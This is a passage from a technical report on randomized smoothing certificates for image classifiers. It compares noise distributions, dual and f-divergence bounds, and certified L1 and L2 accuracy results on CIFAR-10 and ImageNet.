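Near a tie, the cubical radius is e times the Laplace radius, which agrees with the loss rates of the two shapes. When ρ is above about 0.96, Laplace noise certifies a larger radius, even though its level sets have the worst of the three shapes.

The growth rates explain the reversal. For the cubical noise, Φ(p) stays at 0.18/λ over nearly the whole range. For Laplace noise it is p/λ, which is 0.5/λ at a tie but falls below 0.18/λ once the competitors' share p is under 18%. On a confidently classified image, the attacker starts from a very small share, which takes a long shift to raise under Laplace noise. The theorem compares the two noises only at p = 1/2, so it does not cover this stretch.

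### Equal volume and equal variance

Experiments usually compare noises at the same noise level σ, but the theorem is for equal volumes, and shapes of equal volume have different variances. At volume 1 in high dimensions, σ is about 0.289 for the cube, 0.260 for the cross-polytope and 0.242 for the ball. Part of the cube's advantage at equal volume therefore comes from its larger σ. At equal σ, the ball's loss rate is 1.38 times the cube's, compared with 1.65 times at equal volume, and the cross-polytope's is 2.45 times, compared with 2.72.

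A short argument shows that the cube remains the best shape for L1 at equal variance. Suppose the attacker shifts coordinate i. Along each line parallel to that axis, the density must rise from zero to its highest value on the line. At p = 1/2, the loss rate is the sum of all the rises over all the lines, so it is at least the peak of coordinate i's marginal density.

Among densities with a given peak, the uniform has the smallest variance, so the marginal density of a coordinate with standard deviation σᵢ has a peak of at least 1/(2√3·σᵢ). At least one coordinate has σᵢ ≤ σ, and an attack on it has a loss rate of at least 1/(2√3·σ). Uniform noise on a cube attains this bound, so for a close vote, no even density with the same σ does better against L1 attacks.

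For L2 attacks, comparing noise at equal variance strengthens the case for spheres. The ball has the smallest variance of all shapes with a given volume. Reshaping any density's contours into spheres therefore lowers both Φ(1/2) and σ, and stretching the result back to the original σ lowers Φ(1/2) further. In the three-dimensional L∞ example, the four shapes keep the same order at equal variance.

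### The classifier and non-additive noise

The theorem compares noises at a given ρ, but near a tie a small difference in ρ cancels the advantage of the better shape. At equal σ, uniform noise certifies an L1 radius of 0.17σ with ρ = 0.55, Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.57 and Laplace noise with ρ = 0.61.

Yang and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more accurate under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Laplace noise of equal σ. A fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, was equally accurate under all three. In their L1 experiments, cubical noises did better than noises of any other shape they tried.

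All of these results also assume additive noise, whose distribution keeps its shape and moves with the input. Yang and colleagues call such schemes translational. In a general smoothing scheme, each input can have its own noise distribution. The distributions at x and x + v may then have different shapes, so the loss is no longer determined by the projection of one fixed set. Levine and Feizi's 2021 splitting noise is one such scheme. It cuts each coordinate's range at random points and returns only the middle of the piece that contains the value. The cube's optimality does not limit the radius that such a scheme can certify.

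## Certification as an optimization over all classifiers

The level-set and differential methods both start from the geometry of the noise. Zhang and colleagues instead started from the minimization that Lee and colleagues had posed, over all base classifiers with the same ρ, and solved it with a Lagrange multiplier. This gave them the same kind of certificate without having to describe the worst region. They also used the result to argue for a new kind of noise, with a sharp peak at the original image, and reported higher certified accuracy with it. In concurrent work, Yang and colleagues found no benefit from such a peak.

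### From a constraint to a price

Put the input at the origin, and let q be the density of the noise. A candidate classifier is any function f that gives each point a score between 0 and 1. The real base classifier scores 1 where it returns the winning label and 0 elsewhere. For a set B of possible attacks, the certificate is

the minimum of ∫ f(z)·q(z − v) dz over all f and all v in B, subject to ∫ f(z)·q(z) dz = ρ.

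If the minimum is above 1/2, no attack in B can change the prediction.

The Lagrangian drops the constraint and adds a charge for breaking it, at a price μ ≥ 0:

∫ f(z)·q(z − v) dz + μ·(ρ − ∫ f(z)·q(z) dz).

Now f can take its best value at each point separately. Raising f(z) from 0 to 1 costs q(z − v) and saves μ·q(z), so the minimizing f is 1 wherever μ·q(z) is the larger of the two and 0 everywhere else. Substituting this f gives

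μρ − D(μ, v), with D(μ, v) = ∫ max(0, μ·q(z) − q(z − v)) dz.

D is the discrepancy between the original noise, weighted by μ, and the shifted noise. The minimizing classifier returns a competing label on the Neyman–Pearson region, where the likelihood ratio q(z − v)/q(z) is at least μ.

For any μ, the expression is a valid lower bound on the winner's share after the attack. The real base classifier satisfies the constraint, so it pays no charge, and the minimum over all f cannot exceed its true share. The best such bound is the solution of the dual problem:

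the maximum over μ ≥ 0 of μρ − (the largest D(μ, v) over v in B).

The original problem minimizes over all functions on a space with thousands of dimensions, while the dual involves only a single number μ and an attack v. A poor choice of μ makes the bound weaker, but it remains valid.

The three-cell example from the start of the report shows the calculation. The noise falls in cells A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the attacker shifts it one cell to the right. With ρ = 0.9, the bounds are:

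| μ | μρ | D | Lower bound on the winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 0.45 |

The maximum is 0.55, at μ = 2. This agrees with the greedy rule, which gave the competitors at most 0.45, since 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The maximizing μ equals the likelihood ratio of cell C, where the greedy rule used up the probability allowed to the competitors.

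### When the dual bound is exact

For a fixed attack, the best lower bound from the dual equals the minimum, provided that ρ is strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a separating-hyperplane argument, which works because the objective and the constraint are both linear in f and any average of two candidates is also a candidate.

For a whole set of attacks, the dual bound can be loose, because the dual uses the worst attack for each μ separately, whereas a real attacker has to pick one. The bound is still exact if the same attack is worst for every μ.

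The known radii follow from particular values of μ. Under Laplace noise, an L1 attack of size r raises the density by at most a factor of e^(r/λ). Setting μ to this factor gives D = μ − 1 and a bound of 1 − e^(r/λ)·(1 − ρ), which is above 1/2 whenever r is below the tight Laplace radius. For uniform noise, the best choice is μ = 1. D is then the fraction t of the original cube that the shifted cube no longer covers, and the bound is ρ − t.

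The Gaussian case takes one more step. Let Φ be the standard Gaussian distribution function again. For an L2 attack of size r,

D = μ·Φ(r/(2σ) + σ·ln μ/r) − Φ(−r/(2σ) + σ·ln μ/r).

The bound is highest when the first Φ equals ρ, which happens at μ = exp(r·Φ⁻¹(ρ)/σ − r²/(2σ²)). The terms with μ then cancel and leave Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − r/σ), which falls to 1/2 at r = σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ).

At the certified radius with ρ = 0.9, the best μ is 1 for uniform noise, 2.3 for Gaussian noise and 5 for Laplace noise.

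The set of candidate classifiers is also a choice. If it contained only the real network, the bound would be exact but impossible to compute. Restricting the set with other known properties of the network would give larger radii than using ρ alone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this as future work.

### Replacing the shifts with a divergence bound

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, relaxed the problem by enlarging the set of attacks while keeping all the classifiers. An attacker with budget r can shift the noise density q to any q(z − v) within that budget. The relaxation allows every distribution ν close enough to q, including many that no shift produces.

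Closeness here means a bound on one or more f-divergences,

D_φ(ν‖q) = E_q[φ(ν/q)],

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. (The f in the name is this function, not a classifier.) As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method has two steps. Someone first works out by hand the largest divergence, ε, that any allowed shift can cause. A program then checks whether any distribution within ε could change the prediction.

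Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the second step as an optimization problem with only three unknowns: the shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes after the attack. The program minimizes the winner's lead over the runner-up, subject to the shares adding up to 1 and their divergence from the original shares being at most ε. The certificate holds if the minimum is not negative. The noise enters only through ε, so the method works with any noise for which the divergence can be bounded. The differential-privacy and Rényi certificates are special cases.

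The choice of divergence has a large effect on the radius. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ(t) = t·ln t. With two classes and ρ = 0.9, a tied vote has a divergence of 0.51 from a vote of 0.9 to 0.1, so the certificate covers every shift that causes a divergence below 0.51.

| Noise and attack | Divergence caused by a shift r | Certified radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, L2 | r²/(2σ²) | 1.01σ | 1.28σ |
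| Laplace, L1 | r/λ + e^(−r/λ) − 1 | 1.21λ | 1.61λ |
| Uniform, L1 | infinite | none | 0.80λ |

Uniform noise gets no certificate because any shift, however small, moves some of the noise to points where the original density is zero.

The relaxation becomes tight with the hockey-stick divergences, which are, up to a constant,

∫ max(0, ν(z) − β·q(z)) dz,

if one uses every order β. The dual problem explains why. The discrepancy D(μ, v) equals μ − 1 plus this integral for the shifted noise at β = μ, so a bound on the hockey-stick divergence at each order is also a bound on the discrepancy at each price.

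Yang and colleagues object that using all orders is not feasible in practice. Dvijotham and colleagues used hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian noise, because these are hard to estimate for other distributions, and found the Rényi and Kullback–Leibler divergences easier to compute. Yang and colleagues call the resulting radii "too loose" outside the Gaussian case, because their own Laplace baseline, trained in the same way but certified with the exact formula, had better certified accuracy. This is a fair complaint about the published certificates, but not about divergences in general. Li and colleagues had already shown that the Rényi divergence of infinite order gives the exact Laplace radius, so the looseness depends on the choice of divergence.

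A "full-information" version uses many moments of the base classifier's output instead of ρ alone. It certifies larger radii but, according to Yang and colleagues, takes 100 times as long to run as methods based on ρ.

*Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) also studies how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee. The framework has since been most useful where the exact likelihood ratio is infeasible to compute. *CRFL* (2021) applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, and adds noise to the model's parameters instead of the input. Rose and Oprea certify against attackers who tamper with the training data. Their scheme randomly subsamples the training set, then adds noise to the features and labels. The resulting mixture has so many components that sorting its points by likelihood ratio is infeasible.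 Divergences are much easier to handle, because the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their components.

### The thin shell and noise with a central peak

Zhang and colleagues also used the dual to guide the design of noise. They call μρ the accuracy term and −D, evaluated at the worst attack, the robustness term. Noise that stays close to the image keeps ρ high, while noise with long tails keeps the discrepancy D low, and they wanted a distribution that did both.

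In their view, the probability mass of Gaussian and Laplace noise is badly located for this. In d dimensions, the volume at distance s from the centre grows like s^(d−1), so the length of a noise vector has a density proportional to s^(d−1) times the noise density at that distance. In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian vectors with σ = 1 have an average Euclidean length of 55.4 and a standard deviation of only 0.7. Laplace vectors with λ = 1 have an average L1 norm of 3,072 and a standard deviation of 55. Nearly all noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell far from the image, although the density is highest at the image itself.

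To counteract the factor s^(d−1), Zhang and colleagues multiplied the densities by a negative power of the norm:

- for L1 attacks, ‖z‖₁^(−k)·exp(−‖z‖₁/λ);
- for L2 attacks, ‖z‖₂^(−k)·exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2λ²)).

With k = 0 these are Laplace and Gaussian noise. Any larger k makes the density infinite at the centre, and k must stay below d for the total probability to be finite. (A third family, for L∞ attacks, mixes two norms.)

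They illustrated the idea with L2 noise in 100 dimensions. Shrinking λ brings the noise closer to the image but also reduces the variance of the noise's length in proportion to λ². Raising k also brings the noise closer, but leaves that variance almost unchanged, so they expected adjusting k to offer a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Computing a certificate for peaked noise

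The discrepancy D of these noises has no closed formula, but it is easy to estimate once we know the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that D never decreases when an attack changes any one coordinate by a larger amount, so the worst attack has the largest norm allowed. They paired each point on the far side of the shifted centre with its mirror image on the near side and showed that the near side contributes at least as much.

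For L2 attacks the noise is spherical, so all directions are equivalent. L1 attacks require a further step. Moving budget from a coordinate that changes less to one that changes more never lowers D, and repeating this puts the whole budget into one coordinate. The worst attack is therefore (r, 0, …, 0) for every μ, and the dual is exact when the same attack is worst for every μ.

With the attack fixed, the discrepancy is an average over the original noise,

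D(μ, v) = E_q[max(0, μ − q(z − v)/q(z))],

and a program can estimate it by drawing noise vectors and averaging. The constants that normalize the density cancel in the ratio. Every term lies between 0 and μ, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, n samples give an error of at most

μ·√(ln(2/α)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − α. In the practical version of the algorithm, a small first sample selects μ from a grid. Fresh samples then bound ρ and D for that μ, and the program certifies the radius if μρ − D, less the error, is at least 1/2.

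Like the accuracy term, the error is proportional to μ, so it has the same effect as lowering ρ, by 0.006 for 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. As a rough guide, the Gaussian formula gives a radius about 3% shorter at ρ = 0.9. The loss is much larger after 100,000 unanimous votes, when the largest certifiable radius drops from 3.8σ to 2.5σ. Drawing more samples reduces the error and takes little compute because this estimate does not involve the network.

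### The reported gains

Zhang and colleagues tested the new noises on networks that earlier researchers had trained with Laplace or Gaussian noise. Their certified accuracies, with the original noise first and the peaked noise second, were:

| Attack and benchmark | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 49% → 51% | 30% → 34% | 19% → 22% | 14% → 17% |
| L1, ImageNet | 50% → 51% | 41% → 42% | 33% → 36% | 29% → 30% |
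| L2, CIFAR-10 | 43% → 46% | 23% → 25% | 14% → 16% | 10% → 11% |
| L2, ImageNet | 49% → 50% | 37% → 39% | 29% → 31% | 19% → 21% |

The peaked noise did better in every cell, by one to four percentage points. But for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the network and training mattered more than the peak. At a radius of 1, Yang and colleagues certified 39% with ordinary Laplace noise and their own training, compared with 30% for the Laplace baseline here and 34% for the peaked noise.

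For the L2 tests, k was 500 on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues also enlarged the scale λ so that the average length of the noise matched that of the training noise. They followed the same rule for L1. This adjustment matters for the dispute because it undoes the move towards the centre that the peak was added to achieve.

### What the peak changes

Yang and colleagues found that, at equal σ, a singularity at the origin only reduces the radius. One can check this directly for the L1 family. The L1 norm of the peaked noise has a density proportional to s^(d−k−1)·exp(−s/λ), which is a Gamma distribution with shape d − k and scale λ. Its mean is (d − k)λ, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √(d − k).

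Ordinary Laplace noise with the smaller scale

λ₀ = λ·(1 − k/d)

has the same mean norm. Its relative spread is 1/√d, which is 1.8% on CIFAR-10, against 2.0% for the peaked noise with k = 500.

The likelihood ratios of the two noises also nearly agree. Suppose a shift changes the L1 norm at some point by Δ, which is tiny compared with the norm. The power factor then multiplies the density by about exp(−kΔ/‖z‖₁), and the exponential factor multiplies it by exp(−Δ/λ). Nearly all the noise has ‖z‖₁ ≈ (d − k)λ, where the product of these factors is exp(−Δ/λ₀), the ratio for Laplace noise of scale λ₀. Raising k therefore has almost exactly the same effect as shrinking λ, so a developer could get the same trade-off by reducing the scale of Laplace noise.

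This breaks down only when k is close to d. The norm then varies widely, and the peak starts to hold a noticeable share of the noise. For a close vote, the differential method gives a radius proportional to (d − k − 1)λ. Scaling each noise to the same σ in 3,072 dimensions gives:

| k | Relative spread of the L1 norm | Radius near a tie, compared with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 100% |
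| 500 | 2.0% | 99.99% |
| 2,972 | 10% | 98.6% |
| 3,062 | 32% | 86% |
| 3,070 | 71% | 41% |

When the peak has any effect, it reduces the certified radius. As with cubical noise that spreads over many level sets, the loss near the centre outweighs the gain further out.

The L2 family behaves the same way. On CIFAR-10 with k = 500, Zhang and colleagues' adjustment made λ about 9% larger than the Gaussian σ. This noise had the same average length as the Gaussian noise, and the relative spread of its length was 1.4%, compared with 1.3% for the Gaussian. At equal ρ, the two should certify practically the same radius, and a network would have great difficulty distinguishing the two noises.

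The measured gains therefore have no geometric explanation. A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, is equally hard to explain. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.25 was 60% with Gaussian noise, 61% with k = 500 and 56% with k = 2,000, although the spread at k = 2,000 is still only 2.2%. We can't identify the cause from the published tables, because they have no error bars, give the best network at each radius, and do not separate a change in ρ from a change in the radius at a given ρ.

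Yang and colleagues also trained networks on peaked spherical noise, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reused existing networks. After tuning, the certified L2 accuracy only matched that of Gaussian noise. When they tested networks on other noises as well, each network had its best ordinary accuracy on the noise it was trained on, so noise with more of its mass near the centre was not always easier for a network to handle.

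| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, certified accuracy | Existing networks, average length of the noise | Noise at certification | Peak adds 1 to 4 points |
| Yang and colleagues, radius curves | ρ, σ = 1, d = 3,072 | Noise density | Peak only reduces the radius |
| Yang and colleagues, certified L2 accuracy | Training method, range of σ | Noise in both training and certification | Peak matches Gaussian noise |
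| Yang and colleagues, ordinary accuracy | Trained network, σ = 0.5 | Noise at testing | Best on the training noise |

The thin shell is probably not a defect. A noise vector is long because it adds up thousands of small changes, but along any single direction the noise is centred on the image. The argument about cubes of different sizes also applies to spheres. Near a tie and at a fixed σ, the best spherical noise lies entirely on a single shell, and Gaussian noise comes very close to that in high dimensions.

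## Which noise did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Uniform noise gave the highest certified accuracy against L1 attacks on both benchmarks, at every radius that Yang and colleagues tabulated. At a radius of 2, it certified 43% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 16% for Laplace noise. Much of this lead came from the networks, which classified images more accurately under uniform noise. The radius formulas alone don't account for it, because at equal σ uniform noise certifies only a slightly larger radius than the other distributions when ρ is moderate, and a smaller one when ρ is high.

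### How the noises were compared

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of noise at each noise level. For CIFAR-10 they trained a 40-layer convolutional network, Wide ResNet 40-2, for 120 passes through the data. For ImageNet they trained a 50-layer one, ResNet-50, for 30 passes. They used noise augmentation for both, adding fresh noise to each training image every time the network saw it. They kept the optimizer settings the same for all the noises.

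Laplace and Gaussian noise were tested at seven noise levels, up to σ = 1.5. Noises with cubical level sets, such as uniform noise, were tested at those seven and eight more, up to σ = 3.5. Without the extra levels, uniform noise would have had zero certified accuracy at every radius from 3 upwards, because the largest L1 radius it can certify at σ = 1.5 is 2.6. Each figure below is the highest certified accuracy at that radius across all the noise levels tested for that noise.

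| L1 radius | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 48% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 59% | 40% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 51% | 31% | 46% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 43% | 26% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 11% | 33% | 22% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 7% | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 4% | 22% | 17% | 28% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 18% | 14% | 25% |

On both benchmarks, uniform noise certified about as many images at a radius of 2 as Laplace noise did at a radius of 1. Gaussian noise also did much worse than uniform noise, according to results that Yang and colleagues plotted but did not tabulate.

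Two other families with cubical level sets, an exponential one and a power law, roughly matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10 after a search over the exponents, but neither beat it. The theory predicts this because in 3,072 dimensions a well-tuned member of either family is almost the same as uniform noise on a cube. Independent Pareto noise and an exponential family with cross-polytope level sets both did worse than uniform noise, whatever their tails.

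### What the ceiling costs

A ceiling on the radius matters little if the developer can enlarge the cube and the network can still classify the images. To certify a radius of 4, the base classifier needs the following top-class probabilities:

| σ | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.988 | impossible |
| 2.5 | 0.948 | 0.962 |
| 3.5 | 0.901 | 0.830 |

At σ = 3.5, the noise adds a random number between −6.06 and 6.06 to each colour value, which originally lies between 0 and 1. A person would see only static, but the networks still classified enough noisy copies correctly to certify a quarter of ImageNet images and nearly a fifth of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 4.

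Part of uniform noise's lead in the table at the largest radii may come from the narrower range of σ used for Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues trained no Laplace networks above σ = 1.5, so a Laplace certificate of radius 4 needed a ρ of nearly 0.99. With σ = 3.5 it would need only 0.90, though these experiments don't show whether the networks could have reached even that under so much noise. This is less of a concern at small radii, where moderate noise is enough. At a radius of 0.5, uniform noise was still ahead by nine points on CIFAR-10 and seven on ImageNet.

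### Better training and more data

The same uniform certificates improved when Yang and colleagues changed the training. They considered four methods and found that stability training tended to work best. If p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for an image x with label y, and ε is the noise, the loss is

−ln p_y(x) + γ·KL(p(x)‖p(x + ε)), with γ = 6.

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalizes differences between the model's predictions on the clean image and on its noisy copy.

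For CIFAR-10 they also tried two sources of extra data. In pre-training, the network first learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from shrunken images, then received a new final layer and learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In semi-supervised training, the network learned from CIFAR-10 and 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Those 500,000 images had no human labels, so another network trained on CIFAR-10 labeled them.

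| L1 radius, uniform noise | ImageNet, noise augmentation | ImageNet, stability training | CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | CIFAR-10, stability training | CIFAR-10, stability and unlabeled data | CIFAR-10, stability and pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 51% | 51% | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| 2.0 | 42% | 48% | 43% | 47% | 48% | 48% |
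| 2.5 | 37% | 45% | 33% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 43% | 27% | 39% | 38% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 28% | 41% | 22% | 35% | 34% | 37% |
| 4.0 | 25% | 39% | 18% | 28% | 31% | 33% |

Stability training helped most at large radii, where the noise is heaviest. On CIFAR-10 it made no difference at a radius of 0.5 but added 10 to 13 points at radii of 2.5 and above. Extra data added four points at 0.5 and three to five at 4.0, but hardly anything in between.

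Yang and colleagues used the better loss and the additional data only with uniform noise. The advantage of more than 30 points they claim over earlier work at radii of 1.5 and above therefore comes from the noise, the loss and the data together. The noise alone accounts for at most 27 points, at radii of 1.5 and 2.

### Why networks cope better with uniform noise

Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with two other architectures to separate the effect of the certificate from that of the network. They used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and a fully connected network with hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units.

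| Network | Ordinary accuracy at equal σ | Certified L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | The same under all three noises | Uniform ahead, by less than with Wide ResNet |
| AlexNet | Much higher under uniform noise | Uniform ahead |
| Wide ResNet | Higher still under uniform noise | Uniform far ahead |

With the fully connected network, uniform noise had no advantage in accuracy, so its smaller lead in certified accuracy must come mainly from the larger radius at a given ρ. Convolutional networks train better under uniform noise, which gives it a second, larger advantage.

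They then looked for the source of this second advantage with two experiments on Wide ResNet, using a fixed rotation of the 3,072-dimensional input space. When they rotated only the images, uniform noise still gave higher accuracy, but by a smaller margin. When they rotated only the noise, the difference in accuracy disappeared. These experiments compared only ordinary accuracy because the L1 certificates don't necessarily hold for rotated inputs or noise.

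Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a "synergy" between the architecture, the images and the noise, without identifying a mechanism. A likely one is the sharp edge of the uniform distribution. The noise cannot be larger than λ, so if a noisy colour value exceeds λ, the original must have been at least as large as the excess. Similarly, a noisy value below 1 − λ means that the original was below 1 by at least the shortfall. Values in between are equally likely whatever the original was, so they carry no information about it. At σ = 3.5 only about 8% of the noisy values are informative, but that is still about 250 values in a CIFAR-10 image and 12,000 in an ImageNet one.

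This kind of evidence accumulates quickly over many pixels. Take two images that differ by 0.1 in each of k colour values, and an ideal observer who knows both and has to say which one lies behind a noisy copy. At σ = 1, the observer is right 95% of the time once k reaches about

- 1,080 under Gaussian noise,
- 570 under Laplace noise,
- 80 under uniform noise.

The order is different for a small change to a single value, which uniform noise hides best and Laplace noise hides worst. Uniform noise therefore hides the change made by the worst L1 attack, while leaving the broad differences between a cat and a lorry comparatively visible.

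The edge would also explain the ablations. Each first-layer unit of a fully connected network sums thousands of noisy values before applying a threshold, and the noise in that sum is nearly Gaussian whatever its original distribution, so the network cannot use the edge. The first filters of a residual network cover only a few neighbouring pixels, so they can still respond to values beyond λ. Rotating the noise has the same effect as the fully connected layer, because each pixel then receives a weighted sum of thousands of noise values. Rotating the images keeps the edge but destroys the similarity of neighbouring pixels, on which convolution relies. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so by slightly smoothing the edge of the uniform density and measuring how much accuracy the networks lose.

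### Two baselines for one certificate

Published results for Laplace noise differ from each other by more than the improvements some papers claim over it. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Yang et al. report a certified accuracy of 61% for the Laplace baseline, while Zhang et al. report 49%. Both used the tight Laplace radius, so the radius formula cannot explain the difference.

| L1 radius | CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet, Yang and colleagues |
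|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 61% | 50% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 39% | 41% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 24% | 33% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 14% | 16% | 29% | 26% |

On ImageNet, where both groups used a ResNet-50, the baselines agree to within three points. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained their own Wide ResNet 40-2, while Zhang and colleagues certified ResNet-110 networks that Teng, Lee and Yuan had already trained. Chance is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 gap, because the standard error would be about two points even on a test set of only 500 images.

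A later replication casts some doubt on the obvious explanation, architecture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports a Laplace baseline of 60.4% at the same radius and names ResNet-110 as its CIFAR-10 network. If the baseline also used ResNet-110, the 49% must have more to do with how the earlier networks were trained than with their architecture. Nobody has published a test that changes one factor at a time, so the safest comparisons for now are those in which one group trained all the networks the same way, as Yang and colleagues did for their main results.

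### Certifying without sampling the network

In April 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reported much higher L1 certified accuracies, above 80% on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, even at a radius of 3. The paper uses a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet, both trained only on clean images. The baselines in the table use uniform noise and ordinary sampling.

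| Benchmark and L1 radius | Sampling, trained on clean images | Sampling, trained with noise | New method, Laplace | New method, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 10.2% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 10.4% | 59.4% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 10.6% | 43.7% | 78.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 3.0 | 9.1% | 29.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 5.7% | 53.6% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
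| ImageNet, 1.0 | 2.7% | 48.2% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 1.6% | 37.7% | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 0.7% | 30.8% | 48.1% | 49.9% |

The method is also faster. In the paper's L2 experiments, it cut certification time from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 for an ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, it cut the time for one small network from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

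The speed comes from replacing the 100,000 noisy runs of the network with a calculation based on a single run:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its last layer of features responds to tiny changes in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features respond to the smoothing noise in the same proportion, as if the network were linear around the image.
3. Treat the resulting class scores as Gaussian, with a spread that depends on the noise and on uncertainty about the weights of the final layer.
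4. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put the Clopper–Pearson lower limit into the usual radius formula in place of ρ.

The "Laplace bridge" is the conversion in step 4 and has nothing to do with Laplace noise.

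The paper presents the result as a formal guarantee, but the argument has a gap. A certificate needs a lower limit on the probability that the actual network returns the label under the actual noise, and the method computes a limit for the Dirichlet distribution instead. The Clopper–Pearson step covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists, and drawing more lists from the Dirichlet distribution cannot reveal how it differs from the network.

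That difference can be large, because a linear approximation is accurate for small perturbations and smoothing noise is not small. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 28, while an image's length is at most about 55. The paper proves an error bound only for step 4, where it replaces the Gaussian class scores with Dirichlet ones, and not for the linear approximation. The bound assumes that the scores vary little and contains a constant whose value the paper doesn't give. The analysis also assumes Gaussian noise, and the paper leaves the analysis of other noises to future work, although it reports results for Laplace and uniform noise.

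The paper's measurements suggest a wide gap. At a radius of zero, certified accuracy is the share of images on which the correct label reliably wins the vote. For networks trained on clean images and tested with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling put this share at 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The new method put it at 85.4% and 67.0% for networks trained the same way. If the networks are the same, then on at least three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images the new method certified a majority that did not appear in 100,000 actual votes.

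Training with noise raised the sampled figure on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 63.4%, because the networks had learned to recognise noisy images. An accurate estimate of ρ should rise as well, but the new method's certified accuracy fell slightly. The paper attributes the fall to class scores that are closer together and more variable, which makes the approximation less accurate. That may be right, but the method still gives its best results for the networks that handle noise worst.

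The smoothing theorem also doesn't support the certificate for the classifier that returns the most likely class under the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem compares the votes of one fixed base classifier at two inputs, x and x + v. The new method builds a new linear approximation at each input, so the base classifier changes when the attacker moves the image.

The paper reports no attacks, which would test the certificates more directly. An L1 radius of 3 covers every possible change to a single pixel, since each of the three colour values can change by at most 1. If the certificates were valid, then for 81% of CIFAR-10 test images, no change to a single pixel could alter the prediction. Anyone with the network could test this by looking for a counterexample.

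The results also provide little evidence about which noise is better, because the calculation uses only the noise's covariance, which is the same for Laplace and uniform noise of equal σ. The method therefore assigns both noises the same ρ, and any difference in certified accuracy at that σ comes from the radius formulas. The method never runs the network on noisy images, so it cannot detect the advantage that Yang and colleagues found in their convolutional networks.

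For these reasons, the 2026 figures do not belong in the same ranking as certificates that come from sampling the network. Uniform noise with stability training still has the highest results among the additive-noise methods here that are certified by sampling.

### Pixel limits and diffusion models

A sounder way to enlarge L1 certificates is to exploit the requirement that colour values lie between 0 and 1. A defender can reject any image outside this range, so the certificate need not cover attacks that leave it. Voracek and Hein (2023) derived new formulas from this restriction in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* and reported significant improvements in certified L1 robustness.

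With uniform noise at σ = 3.5, restricting attacks to valid images lowers the ρ needed for a radius of 4 from 0.83 to 0.79, with the same network. The worst unrestricted attack shifts one coordinate by 4, which removes 33% of the cube. No coordinate of a real image can change by more than 1, so an attack of size 4 must change at least four coordinates, and four shifts of 1 remove 29%. At radii up to 1, there is no such gain for an image that contains a completely black or white value, because the attacker can still put the whole change into that coordinate.

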